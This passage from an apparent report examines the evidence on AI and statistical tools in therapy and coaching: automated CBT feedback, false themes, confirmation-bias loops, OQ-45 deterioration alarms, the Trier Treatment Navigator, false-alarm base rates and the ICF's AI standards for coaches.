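The system by Pillai and colleagues also drafts feedback. It takes the three lowest-scoring of the five CBT skills and writes one sentence of praise and one suggestion for each. Three mental health experts rated 30 samples from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.62 for how practical the suggestions were, 4.31 to 4.40 for clarity and 4.20 to 4.40 for usefulness, depending on whether the model could consult the therapy manual.

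The experts rated feedback as "useful" if they would feel comfortable giving it to a therapist under supervision. They did not rate whether it was correct. Advice to explore what an event meant to the client can be clear and practical, but still wrong if the therapist spent half the session doing that. Since the model rates guided discovery little better than chance, this could happen fairly often.

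The feedback may also not fit the treatment's timetable. The manual schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8, and the model gave it an average score of only 1.30 out of 6 in weeks 1 to 6. The system always comments on the lowest scores, so it may well advise a therapist in week 3 to start role plays scheduled for later. A human supervisor who knew the manual would notice, but a trainee might follow the advice.

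Pillai and colleagues intend the system to support supervisors, and they warn against relying on it alone to judge a therapist's competence or make employment decisions. With a kappa of 0.46, it could reasonably help a supervisor choose which of forty recordings to listen to first, before she forms her own opinion of the session.

### Themes that appear by accident

Both systems search a large amount of text for many things at once, and such a search produces accidental findings. Suppose a tool checks a client's sessions for 50 themes, such as perfectionism or fear of failure. None of them really applies to him, but each has a 5% chance of appearing by accident. The average number of false themes is

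50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Real clients do have some of these themes. If ten of the 50 apply and the tool finds eight of them, it will also report two of the other 40 by mistake, on average. The counsellor then sees ten themes and can't tell from the list which two are false. The tool can probably quote a remark in support of each, because a client makes so many remarks in twelve hours.

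The number of possible arrows grows faster than the number of themes. Ten themes allow 90 arrows, since each theme can point to the nine others, and a 5% error rate would produce 4.5 false arrows. A majority vote among three models helps if they make mistakes independently. Two of the three would then make the same mistake less than 1% of the time, leaving fewer than one false arrow per diagram. But the models learned from much of the same text and probably share many of their mistakes. Ong and colleagues report that their system still found too many connections, although each one seemed plausible.

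A counsellor could wait until a theme appears in two separate sessions before taking it seriously. The chance of the same false theme appearing by chance in both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so 50 candidates would produce about one false theme for every eight clients. This works only if the second session provides fresh evidence. A tool that reads its own earlier summary first may repeat the false theme, and a theme that appears in ten sessions may rest on one misread remark. Ong and colleagues avoided this by making each network from that session's transcript alone.

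### Causes and silences

A theme can mislead even when it is really in the transcript. A client says that he sleeps badly and that he snaps at his wife, and the diagram shows an arrow from poor sleep to arguments. Perhaps the arguments keep him awake, or a new baby causes both. If he said himself that tiredness makes him snap, the arrow is just his own theory, which the therapy may need to question. Agreement among three models doesn't help, because they all work from what he said. Repeated questionnaires would at least show whether the bad nights came before the arguments.

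In the network diagrams by Ong and colleagues, a theme's weight is the number of remarks it contains, so themes also grow with the time a client spends on them. A man who talks for forty minutes about finding a flat gives housing a heavy weight. If he makes a joke and returns to the flat whenever his brother comes up, the brother gets almost none. The counsellor might find the joke more interesting than the flat, particularly if she saw his face. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their networks miss such nonverbal cues.

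Clients sometimes save the hardest subject for the end of the hour. The therapists hand-sorted remarks only from a 15-minute stretch that stopped five minutes before the end of each session, because the researchers expected the most active work in that stretch. The final networks used whole transcripts, but the accuracy figure for extraction does not measure how well it worked on those last five minutes.

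### How asking about a theme produces more of it

Suppose a tool reports that a client seeks approval. His counsellor had not thought of this, and the next week she asks how he felt when his manager ignored his email. He had barely noticed, but he finds something to say. The new transcript contains more about approval, so the tool gives the theme more weight, and the counsellor asks about it again.

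*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that clinicians who have settled on an idea ask questions that would confirm it and interpret ambiguous answers in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Unlike anchoring, it affects what people look for afterwards.

The best-known demonstration is Snyder and Swann's *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (1978). Fifty-eight students chose 12 questions from a list of 26, some to find out whether a stranger was an extravert and others to find out whether the stranger was an introvert. Those testing for extraversion tended to choose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Some students had heard that the description came from the stranger's personality test, while others had no reason to think it fitted, but this made no noticeable difference to their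 choices. Labelling an AI theme "only a hypothesis" may therefore protect a counsellor less than Ong and colleagues hope.

In a second experiment, 40 students held the interviews. Judges who did not know the hypotheses listened only to the answers. People tested for extraversion came across as more extraverted, and those tested for introversion as more introverted.

The list of questions may have exaggerated the effect, since 21 of the 26 leaned towards one type or the other. *Stereotypical Questions* also notes that the questions in such experiments differed in unsystematic ways. A counsellor can write her own question, including one that favours no theme, such as "How was your week?"

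Therapists in training show a similar tendency, however. In *Decision-making bias in psychotherapy*, Pfeiffer, Whelan and Martin (2000) showed 72 doctoral psychology students a video of a client and therapist. Students given a plausible hypothesis about the client were more likely to look for confirmation than those given a less plausible one. Holding them highly accountable for their answers made no difference. On this evidence, practitioners are most likely to look for confirmation of themes that sound right, and reminding them that they are responsible for their conclusions will not prevent this. Students who formed their own hypothesis also looked for confirmation, so this can happen without any software.

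Evidence from real sessions is weaker. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that clients in 1,573 sessions disclosed slightly more just after a therapist asked an exploratory question. But therapists may ask such questions when a client is already opening up, and the analysis did not measure whether clients said more about the subject of the question. Nobody seems to have tested the loop with themes from an AI tool.

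A developer could weaken the loop by recording who raised a subject first and leaving out the client's answers to questions about it. Practitioners can also look for other explanations. *Clinical Reasoning* recommends holding several hypotheses and asking what would have to be true for each to be right. This may not be enough, because in *Effects of combining feedback and hypothesis-testing*, building hypotheses beforehand did not by itself improve the questions of students who interviewed simulated children about possible sexual abuse.

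### People's formulations disagree too

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human formulations are not a reliable standard to judge them against. *How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) reviewed 18 studies and found that agreement between practitioners ranged from slight to substantial. In *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation* (2005), 115 practitioners worked from the same case description. They mostly agreed about the client's problems but less about the beliefs behind them, and only 44% of their formulations were at least good enough. Spencer's (2024) doctoral thesis on CBT for psychosis also found low agreement in the published studies.

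Some of this disagreement may come from jargon. The experienced clinicians in *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* avoided theoretical terms, and their formulations had a reliability above 0.70. The measure compared how similar two formulations of the same patient were with how similar formulations of different patients were, which is an easier test than agreeing on every point.

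Practitioners also select their evidence. In *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women*, therapists rated certain prejudiced questions as more relevant when the client was described as lesbian or transgender than when she was described as straight and cisgender. Ong and colleagues' system used transcripts in which placeholders replaced details such as gender and ethnicity. This removes one source of prejudice, but it also removes the client's cultural background, which may explain a good deal about her.

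Practitioners may also rate their own work too generously. In *Inter‐rater reliability of the Team Formulation Quality Rating Scale*, psychologists' ratings of their own formulation sessions averaged 22.8, while independent raters' scores averaged 17.5. The two averages cover different numbers of sessions, so the gap is only a rough indication.

All this supports a second reading of the transcript. A counsellor who is concentrating on a client's tears may miss that he has briefly mentioned his brother in each of the last four sessions. Software can find all four passages in seconds, and she can read them and decide for herself whether they matter. Ong and colleagues also suggest that trainees compare their own networks with the system's and explain any differences. This can help even when the system is wrong, because the trainee has to say why.

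The reply doesn't show that the software's reading is good. When experts disagree, there is no firm standard for judging whether a network is right, and the raters hardly agreed about which networks gave insight. A second reading helps most when its mistakes differ from the practitioner's. A list of passages to reread provides that benefit more easily than a finished explanation, which she may simply adopt.

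### A trial that could separate help from harm

A convincing study would produce networks for every client but show them to only half of the therapists, chosen at random. Clients in both groups would complete the same questionnaires, and assessors who did not know which group each client was in would judge their progress. If clients improved more when their therapists saw the networks, the tool would have helped, even if experts disagreed about individual themes.

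Researchers could also use the hidden networks to detect the loop, by following each early theme through the later sessions in both groups and counting how often the therapist raised it. If a theme grew only where the therapist had seen it, and clients there did no better, the tool would have been steering the conversation without helping them. A third group, whose therapists received comments from a colleague who had read the transcript, would show whether the software offers anything beyond an ordinary second opinion.

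Researchers could use role-played clients, add one plausible false theme to a network, and record how many sessions a therapist takes to drop it. It would be wrong to deliberately give false themes to real clients' therapists.

The trial would have to be much larger than Ong and colleagues' study, which had six clients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest benefit (a fifth of a standard deviation on a symptom questionnaire), it would need about 390 clients in each group, and more if each therapist treated several of them.

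Automated supervision needs a similar test. Researchers could randomly assign therapists to receive the feedback or not, and have experts rate their later sessions without knowing who had received it. They would also need to track the clients' progress, because a therapist can learn to satisfy a checklist, for example by setting an agenda every week, without becoming more helpful.

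## Warnings of deterioration and recommendations of treatment

The best evidence for pattern-finding comes from short questionnaires, not transcripts. About 5–10% of clients are worse off at the end of therapy than at the start. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared how well therapists and a statistical method predicted which clients these would be.

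For three weeks, 40 therapists said after each session whether they expected the client to leave therapy worse off. Half were trainees, and the other half had an average of ten years' experience since their doctorates. As Lambert explains in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015), the therapists knew that they were competing against a statistical method and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate, but they could not see the clients' questionnaire scores.

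Eight per cent of the 550 clients would be 44 people, but the therapists predicted that only three would deteriorate. Forty did, including one of those three. Choosing 44 clients at random would have identified about three of the 40. A trainee made the one correct prediction, so the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who deteriorated.

Hannan and colleagues reported that the statistical method identified 85% of the deteriorating clients by their third session and all of them by the end of therapy. Lambert later gave different figures for the three weeks of the contest, 77% in his *Presidential address* (2007) and 90% (36 of 40) in 2015. All of these are far above one in 40. The 100% is the least impressive, because a last score much worse than the first both sets off the alarm and classifies the client as deteriorated, whereas an alarm by the third session leaves time to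 act.

The comparison also favoured the statistical method over the therapists, who had to forecast the result of a questionnaire they couldn't see. That questionnaire supplied both the statistical predictions and the definition of getting worse, as Lambert acknowledged in 2007, and he would have preferred a range of outcome measures.

When few clients get worse, predictions can be right for most clients and still miss everyone who needs help. The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%, but someone who predicted that no client would get worse would also have been right 93% of the time. The statistical method has a lower overall accuracy, about 80% across Lambert's studies, because it raises many false alarms.

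### Why therapists miss it

Therapists tend to be optimistic about their own work. Lambert cites a survey in which 90% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none thought they were below average. Therapists estimate that about 85% of their clients do well, whereas measured improvement in routine care is closer to a third. Clients contribute to this optimism by hiding their negative reactions during sessions. The therapist also has to compare how a client is today with how the same client was when they met, months and perhaps hundreds of sessions ago.

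A therapist's notes may not show that a client is getting worse. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined 70 sessions at an American university counselling centre where the client's score was clearly worse than at the first session. Only 15 of the therapists' notes (21%) recorded deterioration. Two recorded improvement, and 41 did not mention progress. The study then looked at easier cases, where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, and found that only 13 of 41 notes (32%) recorded a decline.

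Some therapists may have noticed the change without writing it down. Even so, software that looks for patterns in signed notes would have had no sign of deterioration to find in most of these cases, however good it was.

### How outcome monitoring raises an alarm

These studies use the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which takes about five minutes. Before each session, the client answers 45 questions about the past week, on topics such as low mood, relationships and work. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 180, and a higher total means more distress. American outpatients average about 81 and people outside treatment about 45. A change of 14 points or more is unlikely to be due to measurement error.

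A single score can't show whether therapy is going well, because people who start in great distress usually follow a different course from people who start with mild problems. Researchers divided the records of 11,492 clients into 50 groups by starting score, with at least 220 people in each, and used a statistical model to produce an expected curve for each group. Lambert describes software that compares a new client's latest score with the curve for people who started at a similar level. The therapist gets a yellow warning if the score is among the worst 15% for that point in therapy, and a red warning if it is among the worst 10%.

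Suppose a client starts at 80, and similar clients usually reach about 70 by the fifth session. A score of 72 then would bring a green message, and a score of 95 would probably bring a red one. The model bases its prediction on the starting score and the response to the first sessions, and adding the client's diagnosis, age or sex, or the therapist's experience, hardly improves it.

The alarm does not show why the client is struggling. In a fuller version of the system, the client then answers 40 more questions about the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from other people and recent events. The therapist receives the answers with a list of possible ways to respond, a package called clinical support tools.

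Lambert describes a student who kept asking her therapist's opinion of wedding dresses. The therapist thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alarm and a poor score for social support, he realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a joint session with the parents. This favourable example comes from a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire, but it shows a sensible division of labour, in which the software flagged a problem and the therapist, who knew the client, worked out what it was.

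### Do clients benefit?

The early trials found large benefits for clients who had gone off track. Lambert summarises a 2010 analysis that pooled six studies from his own group. When therapists received no feedback, 20.1% of these clients deteriorated and 22.3% improved. With feedback and the clinical support tools, 5.5% deteriorated and 55.5% improved.

Later evidence shows smaller effects. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Symptoms fell by 0.15 standard deviations more in treatment with feedback than in treatment without it (plausible range 0.10 to 0.20), and by 0.17 more among off-track clients. OQ-45 scores have a standard deviation of about 25 among American outpatients, so an effect of 0.15 is just under four points, well short of the 14 that count as a reliable change in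 one person.

Feedback also slightly reduced dropout. The odds of dropping out were 1.19 times as high without it, so if 30% of clients would leave early without feedback, about 26% would leave early with it. The researchers counted people who left the study as well as those who left therapy.

The early figures came from one research group, and five of its six studies took place at the same university counselling centre, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. Some of the studies also shared a comparison group. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review of eleven meta-analyses, still calls the one by de Jong and colleagues the most comprehensive. The review reports effects for off-track clients of 0.17 to 0.53, depending on the meta-analysis, and of 0.35 to 0.49 when therapists also had clinical support tools. Warnings therefore seem to help more when therapists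 also get help deciding what to do.

A small average benefit may still justify five minutes of a client's time, and it may go mainly to the clients who most need it. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* pooled six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 participants, and found that which therapist a client saw mattered less when therapists had feedback.

### The Trier Treatment Navigator

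Researchers at the University of Trier in Germany added treatment recommendations to warnings of deterioration. Their Trier Treatment Navigator gives the therapist an overview of a new client's problems, including any risk of suicide, and estimates how likely the client is to drop out. It also recommends whether to spend the first ten sessions working on problems, motivation, or a mixture of both. It makes this recommendation by comparing how the past patients most like the new client fared. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* stresses that therapists may overrule the recommendation.

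From session 6 to session 30, the Navigator also calculates a limit that the client's distress should not exceed. *Why do patients go off track?* reports that the Navigator bases this limit on former outpatients who resembled the client and whose treatment went well, selected from the records of 1,234. A warning therefore means the client is doing worse than similar people who got better.

In *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy*, Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022) tested the system with 538 therapist-patient pairs at the Trier clinic. They randomly assigned 335 pairs to have access to it and 203 to go without. Patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions did better by about 0.3 standard deviations. Feedback on progress had no overall effect, but it helped more when therapists considered it useful.

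The 0.3 difference is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the advice caused it. Access to the system was random, but therapists chose whether to follow its advice. A therapist might depart from the recommendation because the client is in crisis or has refused that way of working, and such a client might do badly under any strategy. Therapists who follow advice may also be more organised in other ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign clients to either the recommended strategy or a different one.

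The lack of an overall effect of feedback matters just as much, because the Navigator is close to the best case for this kind of tool. Its developers trained the therapists to use it and encouraged them to do so, and it drew on data from past patients of the same clinic. A practice that buys a similar product and only gives its staff logins can hardly expect a larger effect. The Navigator now comes in one version for private practices and another for research clinics and training centres, so evidence from ordinary practice may follow.

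A British trial listed in the ISRCTN registry could show more about recommendations. In it, an AI model recommends either cognitive behavioural therapy or a form of person-centred counselling for depression, and the client and therapist then decide together. The researchers randomly assign whole services to use the model or to choose treatments as usual, and will compare how many clients improve reliably on a depression questionnaire. They also plan to record how often people follow the recommendation. If they count every client in the group to which the service was first assigned, the result will include cases where people ignored the recommendation.

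### Risk flags and suggestions from language models

The OQ-45 alarm and the Navigator are narrow tools that use fixed questions and produce a score or a choice from a short list. Researchers can count their mistakes because they later learn how each client fared. Practitioners increasingly encounter much broader tools. *AI and Clinical Practice* (2025), a guide from the British Columbia Association of Clinical Counsellors (BCACC), describes note software that summarises a session and flags "phrases suggesting clinical risk". It also describes systems that alert the therapist when a client's risk score passes a threshold. The guide presents these as examples of what AI can do and gives no error rates for them.

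"I nearly died of embarrassment" usually signals no danger despite the word "died", while "they'd manage fine without me" may be a serious warning. A modern language model can often tell the two apart, which a simple list of keywords can't. To measure how often it succeeds with real clients, researchers would need sessions from many clients, a record of which ones the tool flagged, and months of follow-up to find out who came to harm. Ong and colleagues and Pillai and colleagues, who drew themes and ratings from transcripts, compared their models' output mainly with experts' opinions. Those are easier to obtain but are a weaker standard, since Hannan's experts were wrong about 39 of the 40 clients who got worse.

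The BCACC guide recommends choosing, where possible, tools that report a confidence level. This helps only if somebody has compared the reported confidence with what happened. Of every hundred clients whom a tool rates as 70% likely to deteriorate, about seventy should deteriorate. A language model can write "high confidence" beside any sentence, even if nobody has made this comparison.

Suggested next steps raise the same problem. If a counsellor describes a client who has made no progress since March, a chatbot might suggest setting small weekly activities, which may be excellent advice. The Navigator bases its recommendations on a comparison of past patients with recorded results, so its developers could test whether following them was associated with better outcomes. The chatbot relies on a large body of text about therapy and on what the counsellor typed. If she didn't mention that the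 client's brother died in March, the chatbot can't take his death into account, but its suggestion will sound just as confident.

A counsellor can reasonably treat a chatbot's ideas like a colleague's casual remarks, as something to consider. A risk flag is different because people may come to rely on it. Its vendor should be able to state how many at-risk clients it finds, how many others it flags by mistake, which clients the test included and how long the researchers followed them.

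### How many alarms are false

Two numbers describe the accuracy of an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk clients whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of the other clients whom it correctly leaves alone. Neither number answers the question a counsellor has when a flag appears, which is how likely it is to be right. For that she also needs the base rate, the share of clients who are at risk in the first place:

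share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

Take an invented tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, used with 1,000 clients.

| | 2% at risk | 10% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clients at risk | 20 | 100 |
| True alarms | 16 | 80 |
| False alarms | 98 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 47% |
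| At-risk clients without an alarm | 4 | 20 |
| Risk for a client without an alarm | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The tool is equally good in both columns. When 10% of clients are at risk, nearly half of its alarms are true. When 2% are at risk, six out of seven are false, because clients who are not at risk outnumber those who are by a much wider margin. A vendor could test a tool in a hospital clinic, report its accuracy honestly, and sell it to counsellors and coaches whose clients are mostly in much less danger, and who would therefore get results like those in the left-hand column.

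The numbers are worse if the tool checks each session separately. If five of a counsellor's next 1,000 sessions contained a real sign of danger, the tool would flag four of them, along with about 100 sessions that contained none.

The OQ-45 has the same weakness. According to Lambert's 2007 figures, it flags about 88% of the clients who later deteriorate, but only about 20% of its alarms concern such clients. Many of the false alarms still correctly identify clients whom therapy isn't helping. In the pooled trials, about 20% of off-track clients in usual care deteriorated, 22% improved, and some 58% did not change much either way.

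Responding to such an alarm also does little harm if the alarm is false. The therapist can mention that the client seems to be feeling worse than at the start and ask what might help, and a client who is doing well loses two minutes. A false alarm about suicide can lead to a call to the emergency services or a breach of confidentiality, and the client may never mention dark thoughts again. A tool may therefore be accurate enough to prompt a conversation but far too inaccurate to trigger an emergency call.

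### Alarms that nobody acts on

If six of every seven alarms are false, a counsellor will learn to expect the next one to be false. She may start to dismiss alarms after a glance, including the true ones. This is a reasonable reaction to her experience, and telling her to take every alarm seriously won't change it for long. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce false alarms but also miss more clients at risk.

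Therapists also ignore feedback for other reasons. De Jong and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only those therapists' clients. In another trial, one of the two sites never managed to put the system into practice, and feedback had no effect there. Reports can't help if therapists don't read them, but the first trial doesn't prove that reading them helped clients, because therapists who read their reports may be more conscientious in general.

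Even a therapist who knows that a client has got worse may carry on as before. Hatfield and colleagues found 21 notes that recorded either a decline or the questionnaire score itself. In five, the therapist planned to continue the same treatment, and seven described only what the session had been about. The researchers also sent 300 letters asking American psychologists how they recognise deterioration. Only four of the 36 who gave usable answers mentioned a rating scale, but with so few replies this is a rough guide at best.

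Treatment recommendations can also have little effect on clinicians' decisions. In *Qualitative analysis of clinicians' perspectives*, an interview study of a computerised aid for treating psychosis, clinicians liked how the aid displayed patients' scores and said its recommendations supported their reasoning, but the recommendations did not seem to change most of their decisions. The clinicians may already have been following the guidelines, and some of the recommended treatments were not available to them.

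Recent research has turned to how therapists use the scores with clients. The Czech Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025) summarises an analysis of 47 interview-based and similar studies, and concludes that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists integrate the scores into the session. For *Let's Talk About Us*, researchers asked nine German outpatients and their therapists what helps and what gets in the way when using a navigation system much like Trier's. Such studies can't measure benefit, but they are consistent with the trial results. Therapists are unlikely to learn anything from a graph if they file it instead of showing it to the client and asking, for example, what happened in the second week of May.

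### When no alarm sounds

The opposite mistake is to assume that a client is safe because the OQ-45 has not flagged them. On Lambert's figures, about 98% of unflagged clients avoid deterioration, but so do about 92% of all clients. Not being flagged therefore lowers a client's risk from roughly 8% to 2%, which is useful but does not rule out deterioration.

A warning can also fail to appear for reasons unrelated to the client's condition. The Navigator's limit starts at session six, so a client who gets steadily worse over the first month triggers no warning. According to Lambert, American clients in routine care attend only about four sessions on average, so many would have left before the limit took effect. Clients who stop coming also stop filling in questionnaires. Those who still attend can tick "never" beside every question about despair because they don't want to worry the therapist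 or fear what the therapist might do.

A total score can hide a specific danger. A woman whose sleep and concentration have improved may score ten points better in the same month that her partner becomes violent. Software that scans a transcript can also miss such a danger, because it can flag only what someone said aloud.

Practitioners without a tool miss signs of deterioration too, as Hannan's therapists did, but a tool adds the risk of changing what they do. A counsellor who has always asked about suicide when a client seems hopeless may ask less often once the software shows a green light, which is a form of automation bias. Her clients could then be worse off than before she bought the tool, even if it never gave a wrong warning.

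She can prevent this by deciding in advance which questions she will ask whatever colour the light is, and by reading the client's answers as well as the total. The OQ-45 report lists the answers to five critical questions separately from the score, which makes them easy to check. A client can be well within the expected range even when one of those five answers is something she needs to ask about today.

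## Coaching and the rules of the International Coaching Federation

Most coaching clients are not ill, so a coach would learn little about their progress from a questionnaire that measures distress. Coaches usually judge progress by the goals their clients choose. The International Coaching Federation (ICF) defines coaching as a creative partnership that inspires clients to make the most of their potential. Bozer and Kotte (2026) explain in *AI in the Coach’s Chair* that coaching treats clients as the experts on their own situation and helps them through reflection rather than advice.

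An AI tool that suggests a goal, a theme or a question can upset this arrangement even when the suggestion is good. A counsellor who adopts a wrong explanation from a draft note has made a mistake in her own part of the work, but a coach who adopts a goal from a summary has made a choice that belonged to the client.

### Few rules and few records

In most countries anyone can call themselves a coach. ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), a commentary on its code of ethics, describes the industry as "currently unregulated". ICF has no authority over coaches who never joined. If a member breaks the code, ICF can require extra training or supervision, or withdraw the coach's membership or credential, but the coach can usually carry on working without either.

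Clients often don't pay for their own coaching. ICF calls whoever pays for or arranges it the "sponsor". This is typically an employer, who may expect a report on progress. According to ICF, many coaches write these reports with the client and let the client decide who else sees them. The client can then correct the report, although an employee may hesitate to cross out a sentence that makes the coaching look successful.

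Some coaches keep notes on each session, while others store only the contract and contact details. A coach who has never kept notes may have a full set once she starts using an AI note tool. The notes can help her remember what a client agreed to do, but she has no routine for checking them. A court can also demand them, and the ICF warns that coaches, unlike some other professionals, have no legal right to keep conversations with clients out of court.

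The ICF encourages supervision but does not generally require it. A coach who works alone may therefore have nobody to point out that her sessions have begun to follow the software's themes.

Other risks are smaller than in counselling. A coaching summary does not usually go to an insurer or into a health record, so an invented line is less likely to affect the client for years. Coaching templates are also unlikely to have headings for a diagnosis or a history of abuse, where a model might insert something nobody said.

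### Opening a session from an AI summary

Suppose a company pays for six coaching sessions for an engineer who has just taken charge of a team of twelve. In the first session he talks mostly about redoing his team's work at night, and he agrees to hand over two tasks before the next session. A few minutes before the end he says, "I was happier when I just built things," laughs, and changes the subject.

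The coach's AI note tool writes a short summary, with delegating more effectively as the goal and handing over two tasks as the action. It also suggests opening the next session with the question "What did you learn from delegating this week?" All of this follows from what the engineer said. The summary leaves out the remark about being happier, which fits none of the headings.

Two weeks later the coach comes straight from another call, reads the summary and opens with the suggested question. The engineer has handed over the tasks, so he has plenty to say, and they spend a useful hour on delegation. But he had arrived wondering whether to ask for his old job back. He might have brought it up if she had asked what was on his mind, but she seemed to have a plan for the session.

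She opens the next three sessions the same way. After the fifth, the tool lists delegation as the main theme of every session, although she introduced it herself in four of them. The same loop between questions and transcripts can make a theme grow in therapy. She includes the theme in her report to the company, which had hoped for this result. The engineer approves the report because he really has become better at delegating.

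A researcher who compared the first summary with the transcript would count one omission and no false statements. Yet the engineer has spent most of his sessions on a question that mattered less to him than the one he never raised. A coach who relied on her own notes could have made the same mistake, especially with an employer waiting for results. The tool makes the mistake more likely because it always offers a ready-made way to open the session to a coach who has two minutes to prepare.

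She could avoid much of the problem by asking what he wants to work on before she mentions anything from the summary. If he chooses delegation, she can use the summary to recall the two tasks. Otherwise, she can ask about them later. A counsellor can protect her judgement by writing down her own impression before she opens a draft, while a coach can get an independent view from the client.

Summaries may also restate a client's distress as a coaching goal. If the engineer says that he sleeps four hours a night and dreads Mondays, a tool with a coaching template may write "improve time management". Coaches don't diagnose depression, but they do need to notice when a client might be better off with a therapist, and a coach who prepares from that summary is more likely to miss the signs. Erickson's *Key changes coaches need to know*, from a coach-training school, describes an ICF case study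 that encourages coaches to pause in such cases and explain that therapy may be the next step.

### What coaching tools do

Some tools score the coach as well as summarising sessions. *ICF AI guidelines and the coaching platform* describes how one such platform works, built by Andy Reid, a coach and software developer. The software compares a session transcript with ICF's coaching competencies, which include listening actively, maintaining presence and evoking awareness. It scores behaviours that indicate each competency and links every score to a moment in the transcript.

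The coach can play the recording from that moment. She can also tag the transcript herself and see her tags next to the software's. The platform then suggests areas for her to develop and synthesizes several sessions.

Playing back the recording is a better check than rereading the transcript, because the coach can hear tone and pauses. She can quickly reject a score based on a misunderstood sentence. But if she helped a client by staying silent for a minute, the transcript may contain nothing the software can recognise as presence.

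The model chosen by Pillai and colleagues was little better than chance at rating collaboration and guided discovery in therapy, and coaches try to do similar things. Coaching tools use a different checklist and other models, so they may do better or worse. A coach preparing for a credential might also learn to satisfy the checklist, as therapists can, for example by asking more open questions.

Developers could test these scores fairly easily. ICF already trains assessors to judge recorded sessions from coaches who apply for a credential. With the consent of the coaches and clients, researchers could have a tool score the same recordings and calculate how often its scores match the assessors' scores. They would also need to know how often two assessors agree.

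### Studies of coaches who use AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published such a comparison, checked AI summaries of coaching sessions against recordings, or tested whether clients do better when their coach uses these tools. Bozer and Kotte describe research on AI coaching as mainly conceptual, with few empirical studies, most of which use invented situations, laboratory experiments or students.

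*Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (Haase, 2025) reports the largest recent survey, conducted in January 2025 with 205 coaches through a website that pays research participants. All already used generative AI. Nearly half were health and fitness coaches, and fewer than a quarter were business coaches. About 72% used their main AI tool at least daily, and almost 94% mainly used a version of ChatGPT.

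The coaches Haase questioned used AI mostly for research, writing and administration, and less for giving clients personal feedback. Many wanted it to do more. A common wish was for tools that analyse clients' emotions, recognise patterns in their language and behaviour, and predict difficulties, although nobody has shown that such pattern-finding works in coaching.

Coaches who considered AI more effective also used it much more, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. This does not show that the tools work, because people tend to keep using what they like. Haase combined more than twenty tasks into a single score for most of the analysis, so the results are also weak evidence about summaries in particular. Haase acknowledges that coaches may overestimate their ability to judge AI output.

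Bozer and Kotte interviewed 12 coaches at an Asian coaching firm that had introduced an AI coaching chatbot for its staff. Most of the interviews concerned the chatbot's own coaching, but one coach, aged 23 with a year's experience, also used it to think about her clients. When she struggled with a session, she typed in keywords or themes and read the reply. She said she sometimes used it "like my mentor coach".

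A mentor coach normally gives feedback after observing a session or hearing a recording. The chatbot had only the keywords, so its feedback could not cover anything she had failed to notice. She might still have got useful ideas from it. A new coach with nobody to ask may find even a limited second opinion helpful, though she also has little experience to help her recognise bad advice.

Another coach at the firm complained that the chatbot responded only to the words he had used and could not reach "the topic behind the topic". A third found it good at coaching "the how" but not "the who": it helped with tasks but did not address her as a whole person. The coaches were describing conversations with a chatbot, not summaries, but a note tool with the same bias towards tasks would tend to keep the engineer's two tasks and drop his remark about being happier.

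### Standards for developers

ICF's first detailed text on AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (late 2024), divides coaching software into four types. Scheduling and data-processing applications assist the coach, while interactive applications, such as a habit-building quiz, and conversational applications, such as a chatbot, deal directly with the client. ICF concentrates on the two client-facing types because they probably handle more sensitive data and can reach many people without a human coach.

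Tools that summarise sessions or look for themes fit best under data processing, so they are not the main concern of these standards. ICF's reasoning makes sense for scheduling software, which uses little more than the client's availability, but less sense for a tool that processes everything the client said in an hour. ICF also correctly observes that data-processing output has an effect only if a coach or someone else uses it, but the engineer's coach did use it, and doing so changed what they talked about.

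The gap may exist because ICF set up the working group for the standards in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its examples of data processing include measures of sentiment and scores from individual assessments, but not language models that write up a session.

Some of the standards would still suit note tools. ICF wants developers to show reliability with figures, test a system on a sizeable group before launch, and collect evidence that it works, ranging from client feedback to formal experiments. A company that sells session summaries could, for example, report how often its tool leaves out something the client considered important.

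Developers can choose which parts of the International Coaching Federation's AI coaching standards to meet, and they certify their own systems or hire another organisation to do it. Several of the seven people in the working group that wrote the standards had ties to companies with AI coaching products. They knew the technology well, but they also had an interest in standards that such companies could meet.

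### Standard 2.5 of the code of ethics

Since 1 April 2025, ICF's code of ethics has included Standard 2.5, which ICF wrote with the rise of AI in mind. Under this standard, coaches promise to meet their "ethical and legal obligations" to clients, sponsors, colleagues and the public "directly and through any technology systems I may utilize". The standard lists AI among these systems, along with databases, coaching platforms and other software.

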